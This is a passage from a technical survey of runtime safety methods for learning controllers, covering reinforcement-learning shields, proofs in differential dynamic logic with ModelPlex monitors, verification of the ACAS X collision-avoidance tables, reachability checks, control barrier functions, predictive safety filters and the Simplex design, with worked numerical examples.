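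Enforcing safety doesn't always help an agent learn. In Seaquest, an Atari game in which the player steers a submarine and rescues divers, the shield made the submarine surface before it ran out of oxygen and, while it still had plenty, stopped it from surfacing without divers. The agent broke neither rule, but it scored about the same as without the shield. In the conference version of the paper, Alshiekh and colleagues replaced Seaquest with a maze game like Pac-Man. That shield took just under 7 seconds to compute, and the agent cleared the maze from the first episode onwards.

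These experiments showed that the method works on easy cases. In the grid worlds, the shield had an exact model of the environment, so those results don't show how it performs when the model is only approximate. The evidence on learning speed consists of plotted reward curves.

More recent experiments suggest that a shield helps learning most when avoiding danger is the hardest part of the task. In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a drone had to deliver packages while avoiding a second drone, which the shield's model treated as trying to collide with it. The shielded agent had no collisions and learned the task much faster. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports an even larger gap in a game with an opponent that hunts the agent. Without a shield, the agent never learned to escape, so its reward stayed low throughout training.

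### Adding real time

The water tank shield makes one decision per second. But many requirements depend on the exact timing between events, and dividing time into very short steps would make the game enormous. In *It's Time to Play Safe*, Bloem, Jensen and colleagues (2020) instead use timed automata, which have clocks that run continuously. A transition can test a clock or reset it to zero. In one example, a light must stay on for between 1 and 5 time units whenever someone switches it on.

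Because clocks can take infinitely many values, the algorithm groups states into zones instead of examining them one by one. A zone is a set of clock values described by inequalities such as 1 < *x* < 5. An existing program, UPPAAL TIGA, then solves the game on these zones.

The shield treats waiting as an action. If the system can safely wait, the shield's list includes "delay". When a deadline arrives, the shield removes "delay", and the system has to act immediately.

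Bloem and colleagues also studied how a shield can hand back control after correcting a fault. This is difficult because the shield can't observe the system's internal state, which the fault may have changed. Their shield tracks several hypotheses about what the fault did and discards those that conflict with the system's later behaviour. Once the remaining hypotheses imply the same current state, the shield stops intervening. The guarantee covers only a single, temporary fault of a kind the designers listed beforehand, and the number of hypotheses can grow exponentially.

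They tested the timed shield on a line of simulated cars. The lead car changed speed at random, and a learning agent controlled the rest. The agent had to keep the cars close together but more than 5 metres apart. The table gives the number of crashes without a shield and the average reward in three settings.

| Cars | Crashes in 1,000 runs without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward with a shield after training only | Reward with a shield during and after training |
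|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 703 | 747 | 915 | 603 |
| 4 | 13 | 1,070 | 685 | 393 |
| 6 | 0 | 638 | 617 | 375 |
| 8 | 85 | 477 | 495 | 386 |
| 10 | 983 | 170 | 608 | 342 |

(The paper gives the number of runs as 1,000 in one place and 10,000 in another, but the average run lengths fit only 1,000.)

There were no crashes with the shield, but agents that trained with it earned less reward than agents that received it only after training, for every number of cars. Alshiekh and colleagues found the opposite in most of their tasks. Bloem and colleagues observed that unshielded agents learned to take small risks. Following closely usually earned more reward, because the leader was unlikely to accelerate to full speed and then brake to a standstill. The shield had to allow for that possibility at every step. Bloem and colleagues said they needed more experiments to understand the effect.

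### Adding numbers

The original method works with propositions that are true or false, so someone has to divide a quantity such as the water level into classes by hand. Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, let the formula refer to numbers directly. In their running example, the environment picks a whole number *x* at each step, the agent answers with a whole number *y*, and two rules always apply:

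- If *x* < 10, then the next *y* must be greater than 9.
- If *x* ≥ 10, then *y* must be at most *x*.

Suppose *x* is 5 at one step and 10 at the next. At the second step, *y* must be greater than 9 because of the earlier 5, and at most 10 because of the current 10. The only legal answer is 10, so if the agent proposes 11, the shield changes it to 10. If the first rule had required *y* to be greater than 10, there would be no legal answer and no shield could exist.

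*x* and *y* can take infinitely many values, but the rules use only three comparisons: *x* < 10, *y* > 9 and *y* ≤ *x*. The method replaces each comparison with a true-or-false variable and adds constraints that rule out impossible combinations. For example, when *x* is at least 10, *y* can't be both at most 9 and greater than *x*. An ordinary game solver can handle the resulting formula. During operation, an arithmetic solver turns the chosen truth values back into a number.

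A shield can use the whole winning region or follow a single winning strategy. Following a single strategy is faster to compute, but the shield intervenes more because it also rejects legal actions that differ from the strategy's choice. Either kind of shield can replace a rejected proposal with the nearest safe value. For example, if the safe values run from 6 to 9 and the agent proposes 4, the shield substitutes 6.

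On 13 requirements from earlier research, the shield took about 0.16 milliseconds on average to produce a number during operation. The earlier method took about 0.56 milliseconds and could handle only one kind of arithmetic.

Cano and colleagues extended shields to limits on how fast a quantity changes. A car may have to limit its speed, its acceleration and its jerk, which is the rate at which the acceleration changes. If *s*<sub>*t*</sub> is the car's position at step *t* and each step lasts Δ, then its acceleration is approximately

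(*s*<sub>*t*</sub> − 2*s*<sub>*t*−1</sub> + *s*<sub>*t*−2</sub>) / Δ²

A limit on acceleration therefore involves three positions in a row, and a limit on jerk involves four. Cano and colleagues prove that each state of the game only needs to list one position fewer than that, because the possible next position supplies the last entry, and that in general a shorter list isn't enough. When there are several limits, their algorithm handles speed first and discards every losing sequence before it considers acceleration, and so on. In their experiments, this greatly reduced the computation needed to produce the shield.

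### Computing the shield during operation

A complete table covers every state, including the many the agent will never visit, and the number of states grows quickly with the size of the problem. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2020), in *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems*, compute only the part the agent is about to need. Their method suits agents that make decisions at intervals. A robot driving down a factory corridor, for instance, doesn't have to choose a direction until it reaches the end. While it drives, the shield calculates where the other robots could be by then and how risky each of the next corridors would be. If another robot makes a choice in the meantime, the shield can update the result.

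The researchers tested this on a two-player version of the computer game Snake, where the agent must avoid colliding with the other snake. Looking up to 17 turns beyond the next decision never took more than a second. At 20 turns, the average was still under a second, but the slowest calculation took about three seconds. They cite an earlier shield for a similar game that took about six hours to compute in advance, with a look-ahead of 10 turns. With a look-ahead of 15 turns, the shielded agent never lost through a collision and won about 96% of its games, compared with about 54% for the unshielded agent.

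This shield gives a weaker guarantee than the one for the water tank. It doesn't consider collisions beyond its look-ahead, and it relies on estimated probabilities for the other snake's moves. It also judges each option relative to the safest one available. If *p* is the collision risk of an option and *p*<sub>min</sub> is the lowest risk among all the options, the shield permits the option when

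δ · *p* ≤ *p*<sub>min</sub>

where δ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how strict the shield is. With δ = 0.5 and a lowest risk of 2%, the agent may take any option with a risk of up to 4%. The rule ensures that the agent always has at least one move, but if the safest corridor carries a 40% risk of a collision, the shield will let the agent enter it.

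## Deriving the check from a proof about physical motion

The games in the previous section need a finite list of states, but a train's position and speed can take infinitely many values and keep changing between commands. A designer can divide these values into small steps, as Alshiekh and colleagues did with the water level, but the resulting table grows with every extra quantity and holds for only one set of parameter values. The designer can instead reason with symbols, as in a school mechanics problem, and have a program check each step of the argument. This produces a formula that covers every speed and braking rate, and a computer can evaluate it quickly whenever the agent proposes an action.

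### Programs that include motion

A hybrid system combines decisions made at separate moments with continuous motion in between. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes such systems as hybrid programs, written in a small programming language that treats differential equations as instructions. A version of the language that also allows arbitrary values has seven kinds of instruction:

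| Instruction | Effect |
|---|---|
| *x* := *e* | gives *x* the value of *e* |
| *x* := ∗ | gives *x* any real value |
| ?*Q* | continues if *Q* is true, and otherwise discards the run |
| α ; β | runs α, then β |
| α ∪ β | runs either α or β |
| α<sup>∗</sup> | repeats α any number of times, including zero |
| *x*′ = *f*(*x*) & *Q* | lets *x* change at the rate *f*(*x*) for any length of time, as long as *Q* stays true |

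Several of these instructions leave a choice open. The choice can represent something unpredictable, such as what the driver in front will do, or something the designer prefers not to fix, such as which of several safe actions a learning agent will take. A proof that covers every possible choice therefore applies to any agent that chooses among those options.

Differential dynamic logic is a language for statements about hybrid programs. Its central expression is [α]*P*, which means that *P* is true after every possible run of α. Since a differential equation can stop at any moment, this includes every moment of the motion. A safety theorem usually has the form

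Init → [(Ctrl ; Plant)<sup>∗</sup>] Safe

Here Ctrl is the controller and Plant is the physics. The formula means that if the system starts in a state satisfying Init, it stays safe however often the controller makes a choice and the physics responds.

Intuition is a poor guide to whether such a formula is true. Platzer gives the example of a ball that starts at height *H*, bounces under gravity and never rises above *H*. The formula for this is false, though it seems obvious, because it doesn't rule out the ball being thrown upwards. The true version adds that the ball starts at rest and that gravity pulls downwards. To keep the notation simple, it also assumes that the ball loses no speed when it bounces.

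### A train that has to stop in time

Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, explain the method with a train that must stop before a point *e* on the track. The train is at position *x* and moves at speed *v*. At each decision it can brake at rate *B* or accelerate at rate *A*, and the next decision comes at most *T* seconds later. The model is:

- Init: *A*, *B* and *T* are positive, and *x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*
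- Ctrl: (*a* := −*B*) ∪ (?(*x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*) ; *a* := *A*)
- Plant: *t* := 0 ; {*x*′ = *v*, *v*′ = *a*, *t*′ = 1 & *t* ≤ *T* ∧ *v* ≥ 0}
- Safe: *x* ≤ *e*

The train may always brake, but it may accelerate only if it passes the test in the second line. In that test, *vT* + *AT*²/2 is the distance the train covers while accelerating for *T* seconds. By then its speed is *v* + *AT*, and the last term is the distance it needs to stop from that speed.

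Suppose the train is moving at 20 metres per second, with *A* = 1, *B* = 2 and *T* = 1. If it accelerates for time *T*, it travels 20.5 metres and reaches 21 metres per second. It then needs 21²/4 = 110.25 metres to stop. It therefore needs 130.75 metres of free track to accelerate, but only 20²/4 = 100 metres if it brakes immediately.

With 120 metres left, the train is still safe, but the check must block acceleration. After a second of acceleration, the train would have 99.5 metres left and need 110.25 to stop, so it would overshoot by 10.75 metres even under full braking. The check is also as permissive as the model allows, because it blocks acceleration only when accelerating could make the train overshoot if the next decision came a full *T* seconds later.

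### The loop invariant

The controller and the physics can repeat any number of times, so nobody can check every run separately. The proof instead uses a loop invariant, which is a formula that stays true each time the loop repeats. It describes an invariant set, like the one for the car near the cliff. For the train, the invariant is

*x* + *v*²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*

The left-hand side is the point where the train would stop if it braked now. The proof has to establish three things:

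1. **The invariant holds at the start.** It does, because it is part of Init.
2. **The invariant implies safety.** It does, because *v*²/(2*B*) is never negative, so *x* is at most *e*.
3. **One pass through the loop preserves the invariant.** If the train brakes, the stopping point moves at the rate *v* + *v*(−*B*)/*B* = 0, so it stays where it is. If the train accelerates, the stopping point moves forward at the rate *v* + *vA*/*B*. It is furthest forward after *T* seconds, when it equals the left-hand side of the controller's test. Since the train passed that test, the stopping point is still no further than *e*.

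This argument uses no specific numbers, so it applies to any train for which *A*, *B* and *T* are positive.

KeYmaera X is a theorem prover, a program that helps people construct such proofs and checks every step. It uses axioms to replace statements about programs with simpler ones. For example, [α ∪ β]*P* is equivalent to [α]*P* ∧ [β]*P*, which splits the train's proof into a braking case and an accelerating case. [?*Q*]*P* is equivalent to *Q* → *P*, so the prover can assume in the accelerating case that the train passed the test. If a differential equation has a simple solution, the prover can replace the equation with that solution. Only arithmetic with real numbers then remains to be proved.

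KeYmaera X can find some invariants automatically, but people often guide the proof. A mistake in their guidance can't make a false theorem pass, because a small core of the program checks every step. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) describes new proof techniques that need only small additions to this core.

### From the proof to a test during operation

The theorem covers the controller in the model, but a neural network may be driving the real train. To apply the theorem, a program must check whether the model's controller could have made the same choice as the network. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive this check automatically from the model.

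Monitoring the invariant alone would detect the danger too late, because once the invariant is false, the train can no longer stop in time. The test has to reject the action while the invariant still holds.

ModelPlex starts from a second expression in the logic, ⟨α⟩*P*, which means that at least one run of α makes *P* true. Write *a*⁺ for the acceleration that the network has chosen. The question is then whether

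⟨Ctrl⟩(*a* = *a*⁺)

is true, meaning that some run of the model's controller ends with that acceleration. (The full version also requires the other variables to match.) The prover can't settle this in advance, because the answer depends on where the train is and how fast it is moving. But it can simplify the formula with the same kinds of axioms as before. It removes any part that is always true and keeps the rest as a condition to check during operation. For the train, the result is

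*a*⁺ = −*B* ∨ (*a*⁺ = *A* ∧ *x* + *vT* + *AT*²/2 + (*v* + *AT*)²/(2*B*) ≤ *e*)

This is an action check φ(*s*, *a*) as defined in the first section. Each simplification either preserves the condition's meaning or makes it stricter, so the check is sound and the model allows every action that passes. The stricter steps can cause false alarms, in which the check rejects an action the model allows.

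The method also handles actions with a continuous range of values. In Mitsch and Platzer's main example, a controller can pump up to 1 litre per second into or out of a tank. If the tank holds at most *m* litres, now contains *x* litres, and the next decision comes within ε seconds, the check permits a flow *f* when

−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/ε

With room for 0.3 litres and half a second until the next decision, the controller can therefore add at most 0.6 litres per second.

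Almost all the computing happens before the system starts. Proving that an arithmetic formula holds for all values can take doubly exponential time, but evaluating it for known values takes time proportional to its length. Computers round numbers, so Mitsch and Platzer replace each value with a small interval that is certain to contain it. The check passes an action only if the condition holds throughout the intervals, which makes the check slightly more conservative than the exact condition. If the check rejects an action, the system uses a fallback that the proof covers, such as braking.

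A software error could still mean that the proof doesn't hold for the machine. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) address this in *VeriPhy*, which uses three theorem provers to extend the proof to the executable controller and its monitors. They tried these on robot hardware. Safety then depends on whether the physical environment behaves as the model describes. ModelPlex can generate monitors to check this too. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses them to detect a wrong model, while Feng and colleagues let the agent refine the model's bounds from measurements.

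### Limiting a learner's choices

A safety proof establishes which actions are permitted, but not which one is best. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*, Fulton and Platzer (2018) apply the ModelPlex check to every available action at each step and let a reinforcement learner choose among those that pass. They call the method justified speculative control because the learner may also try unverified actions once a monitor detects that the model no longer fits the environment.

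They prove that if the model is accurate, the system stays safe throughout learning, whatever learning algorithm is used. The proof also covers the final learned policy, provided a fallback already known to be safe is available.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method on a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, in which a car must follow another without hitting it. The learner could brake, accelerate or keep its speed relative to the leader. After training, they ran the learned policy from each of 12,848 starting states in which a crash was avoidable. They counted how often the car crashed, fell so far behind that it lost the leader, or followed steadily.

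| Training steps | Method | Crashed | Fell behind | Followed steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | With the check | 0 | 12,559 | 289 |
| 1,000 | Without | 10,644 | 2,162 | 42 |
| 100,000 | With the check | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| 100,000 | Without | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |

The check prevented every crash, as the theorem predicts, but the protected car fell behind from more than 96% of the starting states. The paper's text describes this as significantly fewer cases than without the check, but its figures show more than five times as many. The protected learner followed steadily more often than the unprotected one, but still from under 4% of the starting states after the longest training.

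Falling behind was possible because the model requires only that the cars never collide. Fulton and Platzer point out that a controller could satisfy this requirement by always increasing the gap. Any incentive to keep up has to come from the reward. The experiment supports the safety theorem, but its learner was too weak to show how well a protected agent can drive.

The cruise-control check received exact positions from the simulator. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of check to agents that see only images. A separate neural network finds the objects that matter for safety and passes their positions to the check. The paper's introductory example uses the train's stopping formula in a slightly different form and subtracts a margin for errors in the measured position. With a margin of 5 metres, the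 train above would need a measured distance of at least 135.75 metres before it could accelerate.

The agent entered no unsafe state in any of the four simulated environments. The guarantee assumes that the network's position errors never exceed a known bound, which a safety proof about motion can't establish. The check needs to recognise only the objects relevant to safety, because the learning agent can still use the whole image.

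### Checking advice to pilots

The US Federal Aviation Administration developed ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft, to succeed an earlier system, TCAS. When another aircraft, the intruder, comes too close, ACAS X issues an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more" or "do not descend". It takes its advisories from a table of scores, which the designers computed by modelling encounters as a Markov decision process with a large penalty for near-collisions and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

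Like a neural network, this table comes from optimisation and is too large for anyone to inspect. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, studied a version with two parts, of 698,819 and 38,053,125 points. The system interpolates between the points. They could not prove that the aircraft always avoid each other, because two aircraft flying head-on may already be too close for any manoeuvre to help. Instead, they worked out where each advisory is safe.

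A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. These distances define a flat cylinder, called a puck, around the pilot's own aircraft. An advisory is safe if the other aircraft stays outside the puck for every way the pilot might comply with it.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height, and the horizontal distance between them shrinks by 800 feet per second. The pilot receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, which is 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at no less than a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. If the pilot reacts immediately, the aircraft climbs about 39 feet while reaching that rate, and after *t* seconds it has climbed at least 25*t* − 39 feet. It takes just under 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The horizontal distance shrinks by about 4,440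 feet in that time and must still be 500 feet at the end, so the advisory is safe if the intruder starts more than about 4,940 feet away.

The full analysis allows the pilot up to five seconds to react to an advisory, or three if it strengthens an earlier one. During that delay, the pilot may accelerate vertically at up to a third of gravity, even in the wrong direction.

The resulting formula has the same form as the one for the train. If the intruder starts in the safe region and the system only issues advisories whose safe regions contain the intruder, no near-collision can occur, however often the advisory changes. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) reports a proof of this theorem in KeYmaera X for pilots who react immediately, then extends the method to delayed reactions.

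"Clear of conflict", which tells the pilot that no action is necessary, needs a different rule. The researchers count it as safe only if the system could still issue a safe advisory one second later. This is the first section's condition that a safe action must still exist afterwards.

### Comparing the proof with the table

Jeannin and colleagues then compared the table's advisory at its grid points with the advisories they had proved safe there. They found parts of the table that were provably safe, as well as counterexamples in which following the advisory could lead to a near-collision. They passed the results to the ACAS X team, with whom they were working while the system was still under development.

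Some counterexamples were not faults, because the 2015 analysis rejected any advisory that would be unsafe if the pilot followed it forever, even though ACAS X might strengthen or reverse it a few seconds later. In their 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues also accept an advisory if a later one can correct it in time. This change matters most for mild advice such as "do not descend", and they used it to find more unexpected behaviour in ACAS X.

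A match between the table and a safe region doesn't fully guarantee safety either, because the proof applies only if both aircraft keep a straight horizontal course, the intruder's vertical speed stays constant, and the sensors make no errors. The comparison also leaves out corrections that ACAS X makes during flight, for example when the aircraft is near the ground.

The comparison happened before flight, but the safe regions do not depend on how the system chooses its advice, so they remain valid when the designers change the table. The same formulas could also check each advisory just before the pilot receives it, whereas verifying a neural network that replaces the table would mean analysing the network itself.

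### When the other pilot also has a choice

The assumption that the intruder flies straight is a serious limitation, because its pilot may also be trying to avoid a collision. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after TCAS and air traffic control gave conflicting instructions.

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) therefore models the encounter as a game between the two pilots. The game resembles the shield games of the previous section, but the aircraft move continuously. In each round, the system issues an advisory and the pilot chooses an acceleration. The intruder then chooses its own acceleration, and both aircraft follow the equations of motion. Because the intruder chooses second, the first pilot must choose an acceleration that works whatever the intruder does. Some versions of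 the model let the intruder change its vertical speed, and another lets it change its horizontal direction.

The researchers had to limit how sharply the intruder can manoeuvre, because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. Within those limits, they proved that the first pilot always has a manoeuvre that avoids a collision if the encounter starts in the safe region.

This result is stronger about the intruder but weaker about the pilot. The earlier theorem covers every way of complying with the advisory, while the game theorem proves that a winning strategy exists, which protects the aircraft only if the pilot follows that strategy.

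### The work behind the proof

The most laborious part of the ACAS X proof was turning the definition of a safe region into something a computer could check quickly. The definition requires the intruder to be outside the puck at every future moment, and a program can't test infinitely many moments. General algorithms can remove "at every moment" from such a formula, but they may take too long or produce a huge result. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out the boundary of each region by hand, from parabolas and straight lines, and then proved that it matched the definition.

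Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin (2022) say that the ACAS X proofs took significant manual effort, and they automate this geometric step in *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*. Seen from the side, the puck is a rectangle moving along the aircraft's path. The region it sweeps out lies mostly between the paths of two opposite corners, and the direction of travel determines which two. A program can therefore decide whether an obstacle is in danger of being hit by checking whether it lies between those two paths.

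Checking only the corners would make the test unsound. When the aircraft changes from descending to climbing, a different pair of corners takes over, and the bottom edge of the rectangle sweeps through a small notch that lies outside both pairs of curves. The algorithm therefore also checks the whole rectangle at each point where the pair changes. Kheterpal and colleagues prove that the final test always gives the same answer as the original definition. Their method works for shapes that move in two dimensions without rotating. It doesn't automate the other part of the proof, which derives the aircraft's path from its equations of motion.

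Even a small change to a design can invalidate its safety proof. Prebet and Platzer show how to prove that a change preserves safety, so engineers can keep the rest of the proof. KeYmaera X can handle some of these changes automatically, while others require a new proof about the part that changed.

In their example of a harmful change that looks innocent, an engineer adds the instructions ?*y* = 0 ; *y* := 1 to the loop, where *y* is a new variable that starts at 0 and nothing else uses. The first pass through the loop works as before and sets *y* to 1. On the second pass, the test fails and the logic discards the run. A safety proof for the new model could be valid, but it would cover only the controller's first decision.

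## Checking actions during operation: reachable sets, barrier functions and backup plans

The formulas in the previous section came from proofs that engineers finished before the system started. That works for a train with one fixed stopping point, but a self-driving car meets a new arrangement of cars, cyclists and pedestrians every few seconds, and nobody can work out a safe region for each one beforehand. The alternative is to do much of the reasoning during operation, using the latest measurements each time the agent proposes an action.

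Engineers mainly use three methods. They can compute a set containing every state the action could lead to, limit how fast the system may approach unsafe states, or accept an action only if they can find a safe way to continue after it.

### Enclosing every possible outcome

The exact reachable set of an action usually has a complicated shape, so programs enclose it in a simpler shape and check whether that shape lies inside an invariant set.

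One popular shape is the zonotope. It has a centre *c* and a list of vectors *g*<sub>1</sub>, …, *g*<sub>*m*</sub>, called generators, and it contains every point of the form

*c* + β<sub>1</sub>*g*<sub>1</sub> + … + β<sub>*m*</sub>*g*<sub>*m*</sub>, with each β between −1 and 1

In one dimension a zonotope is an interval, and in two it is a polygon whose opposite sides are parallel. Each generator can represent one source of uncertainty, such as a sensor error or a gust of wind. Zonotopes are convenient because predicting them takes little computation. If the model of the motion is linear, the program multiplies the centre and the generators by a matrix, then adds new generators for new disturbances.

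Krasowski and colleagues describe the invariant set by a list of linear inequalities, *Cs* ≤ *q*, where each row is one flat boundary. The whole zonotope lies inside the set exactly when

*Cc* + |*CG*|**1** ≤ *q*

Here the columns of *G* are the generators, the bars take the absolute value of each entry, and multiplying by **1**, a column of ones, adds up the entries in each row. For each boundary, the first term is the position of the centre relative to that boundary. The second term adds up the most that each generator can move the state towards the boundary, which gives the worst case, where they all move it the same way.

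Take a robot on a rail that must not go past the 10-metre mark, so *C* = 1 and *q* = 10. To keep the example simple, suppose that it can stop instantly, so every position up to 10 metres is safe. The agent proposes a move that should end at 9.2 metres, but the position sensor can be wrong by 0.5 metres and the motor by 0.4. The test gives

9.2 + 0.5 + 0.4 = 10.1 > 10

so the check rejects the move, even though the expected position is 80 centimetres short of the mark. A move to 9 metres would pass, because its worst case is 9.9.

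For their pendulum and drone, Krasowski and colleagues computed the invariant set in advance, so during operation they only had to run this single-step test. A car in traffic also has to predict what others will do, often several seconds ahead. In *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, Althoff and Dolan (2014) calculated the area that an automated car could occupy, allowing for sensor noise and disturbances, and tested whether it overlapped the areas that other road users could occupy. They tried the method in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University.

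Verifying a plan takes more computation when there are more road users, but the time available for a decision is fixed. Gruber and Althoff, in *Anytime Safety Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, therefore start with a coarse model that gives a quick, conservative answer, and refine it for as long as time allows. Because even the coarse model is conservative, the car won't accept an unsafe plan if time runs out early, though it may reject a safe one.

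### Limiting the approach to danger

A control barrier function turns a safety requirement into a limit on the action. The designer chooses a function *h* of the state that is zero or positive inside an invariant set and negative outside it. The action must then satisfy

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α(*h*)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge of the set, *h* may fall quickly. The permitted rate shrinks as the system gets closer, and at the edge *h* may not fall at all, so a system that starts inside the set stays there.

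Suppose a vehicle is 10 metres from a wall and controls its speed directly. Let *h* be the distance to the wall and let α(*h*) = 0.5*h*. If the vehicle drives towards the wall at speed *v*, then d*h*/d*t* = −*v*, and the condition becomes

−*v* ≥ −0.5 × 10, or *v* ≤ 5

If the agent requests a speed of 8 metres per second, the filter reduces it to 5. At 4 metres from the wall, the limit is 2 metres per second. A vehicle that always drives at the limit keeps getting closer to the wall but never reaches it.

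(Sources differ on the sign. Yüksel and colleagues use a condition equivalent to the one above, but Krasowski and colleagues print it without the minus sign. Taken literally, their version would force this vehicle to back away from the wall at 5 metres per second or more.)

One of the example's two simplifying assumptions is that the filter updates the speed continuously. If it acted only every three seconds, a vehicle moving at the permitted 5 metres per second would have time to travel 15 metres between updates, and would hit the wall before the next one. With this choice of α, updates must come at least every two seconds.

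The other is that the vehicle can change speed at will. At 100 metres from the wall the limit is 50 metres per second, and a vehicle that follows the limit from there has to brake at 25 metres per second squared, about two and a half times the acceleration of gravity and more than any ordinary car can manage. For a vehicle with limited brakes, *h* has to include the stopping distance, for example as the distance to the wall minus *v*²/(2*b*), where *b* is the braking rate. This function describes the invariant set from the first section. Finding a suitable *h* is the hard part of the method, especially among moving obstacles.

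Once the designer has *h*, the filter looks for the action closest to the agent's choice among those that satisfy the condition. In many machines the action enters the equations of motion linearly, so the condition is a linear inequality and the search is a quadratic program, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.

A barrier function can also enforce a deadline. In the charging example from earlier, Yüksel and colleagues let *h* be the time left minus the longest time the trip could take. Suppose a robot can move at 3 metres per second, but a disturbance can slow it by 1 metre per second. The charger is 60 metres away, on a vehicle that may drive away at 0.5 metres per second, and the robot must reach it within 50 seconds. In the worst case, the robot has to cover 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 85 metres at 2 metres per second, which takes 42.5 seconds. This leaves *h* at 7.5 seconds, so the robot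 can still explore a little. As *h* approaches zero, the filter increasingly restricts it to actions that bring it closer to the charger. Yüksel and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

### Accepting an action only with a way out

It is often easy to find a small invariant set, such as "standing still on an empty road", and very hard to find a large one. A predictive safety filter needs only a small one. Like the plan-based check in the first section, it accepts an action if a sequence of further actions leads safely into this set. It stores that sequence as the fallback.

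For example, a car is driving at 10 metres per second towards an obstacle 25 metres away. It can brake at 5 metres per second squared and makes one decision per second.

- The agent proposes to keep its speed. After one second the car would have 15 metres left and need 10 to stop. The filter accepts the action and stores the plan "brake to a standstill".
- A second later, the agent proposes to keep its speed again. This would leave 5 metres, and the car would still need 10 to stop. The filter finds no safe continuation, so it carries out the stored plan. The car stops 5 metres from the obstacle.

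The stored plan makes the induction from the first section work. Even if the search finds nothing or the computer runs out of time, the rest of the previous plan is still valid.

As Krasowski and colleagues write it, the filter solves an optimisation problem. It looks for a sequence of actions *a*<sub>0</sub>, …, *a*<sub>*L*−1</sub> whose first action is as close as possible to the agent's proposal, such that

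- each predicted state follows from the one before according to the safety model,
- every predicted state satisfies the safety requirement, and
- the last state, *s*<sub>*L*</sub>, lies in the invariant set.

If the model includes disturbances, the filter has to predict a set of possible states at each step instead of a single one.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a trade-off between the size of the invariant set and the length of the prediction. A larger set takes more work beforehand, but a smaller one requires a longer prediction, which gives errors in the model and the measurements more time to build up. They also point out that programs usually check a plan at a finite number of moments. This doesn't strictly prove that the system stays safe in between, although finer steps or an added margin can close the gap.

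The choice of fallback also affects passengers' comfort. *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) considers how hard a car should brake in its emergency plan. Gentle braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the check must predict other road users' movements over a longer period and rejects more actions. From 50 kilometres per hour, a car needs about 7 seconds to stop at 2 metres per second squared and 3.5 seconds at 4. The researchers chose 4 metres per second squared as a compromise.

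A filter that stays as close as possible to one proposed plan can keep a car safe without getting it to its destination. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, simulated a car with four possible parking spots and a learned policy that gave each spot a weight. In half of the 100 scenarios, a wall blocked the spots that the policy preferred at first. With a two-second prediction, a filter that followed only the preferred option got the car to a spot in all 50 open scenarios but in none of the 50 blocked ones, where it couldn't redirect the car. Jun and Joa's filter, which considered all four options at once, got the car to a spot in 99 of the 100 scenarios, with no collisions.

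The filter doesn't require its plan to end in an invariant set. This matters little in the simulation, because the car reaches any commanded speed, including zero, within a tenth of a second. A real car needs distance to brake, so a two-second prediction without a safe end point would not support the same guarantee.

Other researchers learn the filter itself. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a predictive filter without a model of the system, then gives a sufficient condition for proving the filter safe. It needs much less computation per step than a conventional predictive filter, but the certificate doesn't yet cover uncertainty in the system, and the researchers haven't yet tried the filter on real machines. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports a test on a real vehicle. A driver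 tried to race around an oval track while a learned filter corrected the commands. The filter changed the steering by up to 0.6 radians (about 34 degrees) and slowed the car ahead of turns. The car stayed on the track, even when the driver misjudged a bend. This is good evidence that the filter anticipates danger on real hardware, but it isn't a proof of safety, which would also have to cover situations that didn't arise in the test.

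### The Simplex design

Predictive filters resemble an older design called Simplex, in which an unverified advanced controller normally runs the system. A monitor detects danger and switches to a simpler, trusted controller while that controller can still keep the system safe. Hobbs and colleagues use the term run-time assurance for this whole family of designs, including those that adjust a command instead of replacing it.

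In a standard Simplex system, engineers must prove in advance that the trusted backup controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. The backup can then be a controller that works well but is hard to verify, such as a neural network, because the system only relies on plans that have passed the check. In one case study, neural networks steering groups of simulated F-16s sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

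A system that switches to a backup controller needs a rule for switching back. An unlatched system returns control as soon as the danger condition clears, which can make it switch rapidly between the two controllers. This is unpleasant for passengers and can wear out moving parts. A latched system leaves the backup in control until it meets a separate condition, such as a fixed delay or a person's approval. Barrier functions avoid rapid switching by changing the command gradually, but they require more computation.

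### Fail-safe trajectories for cars

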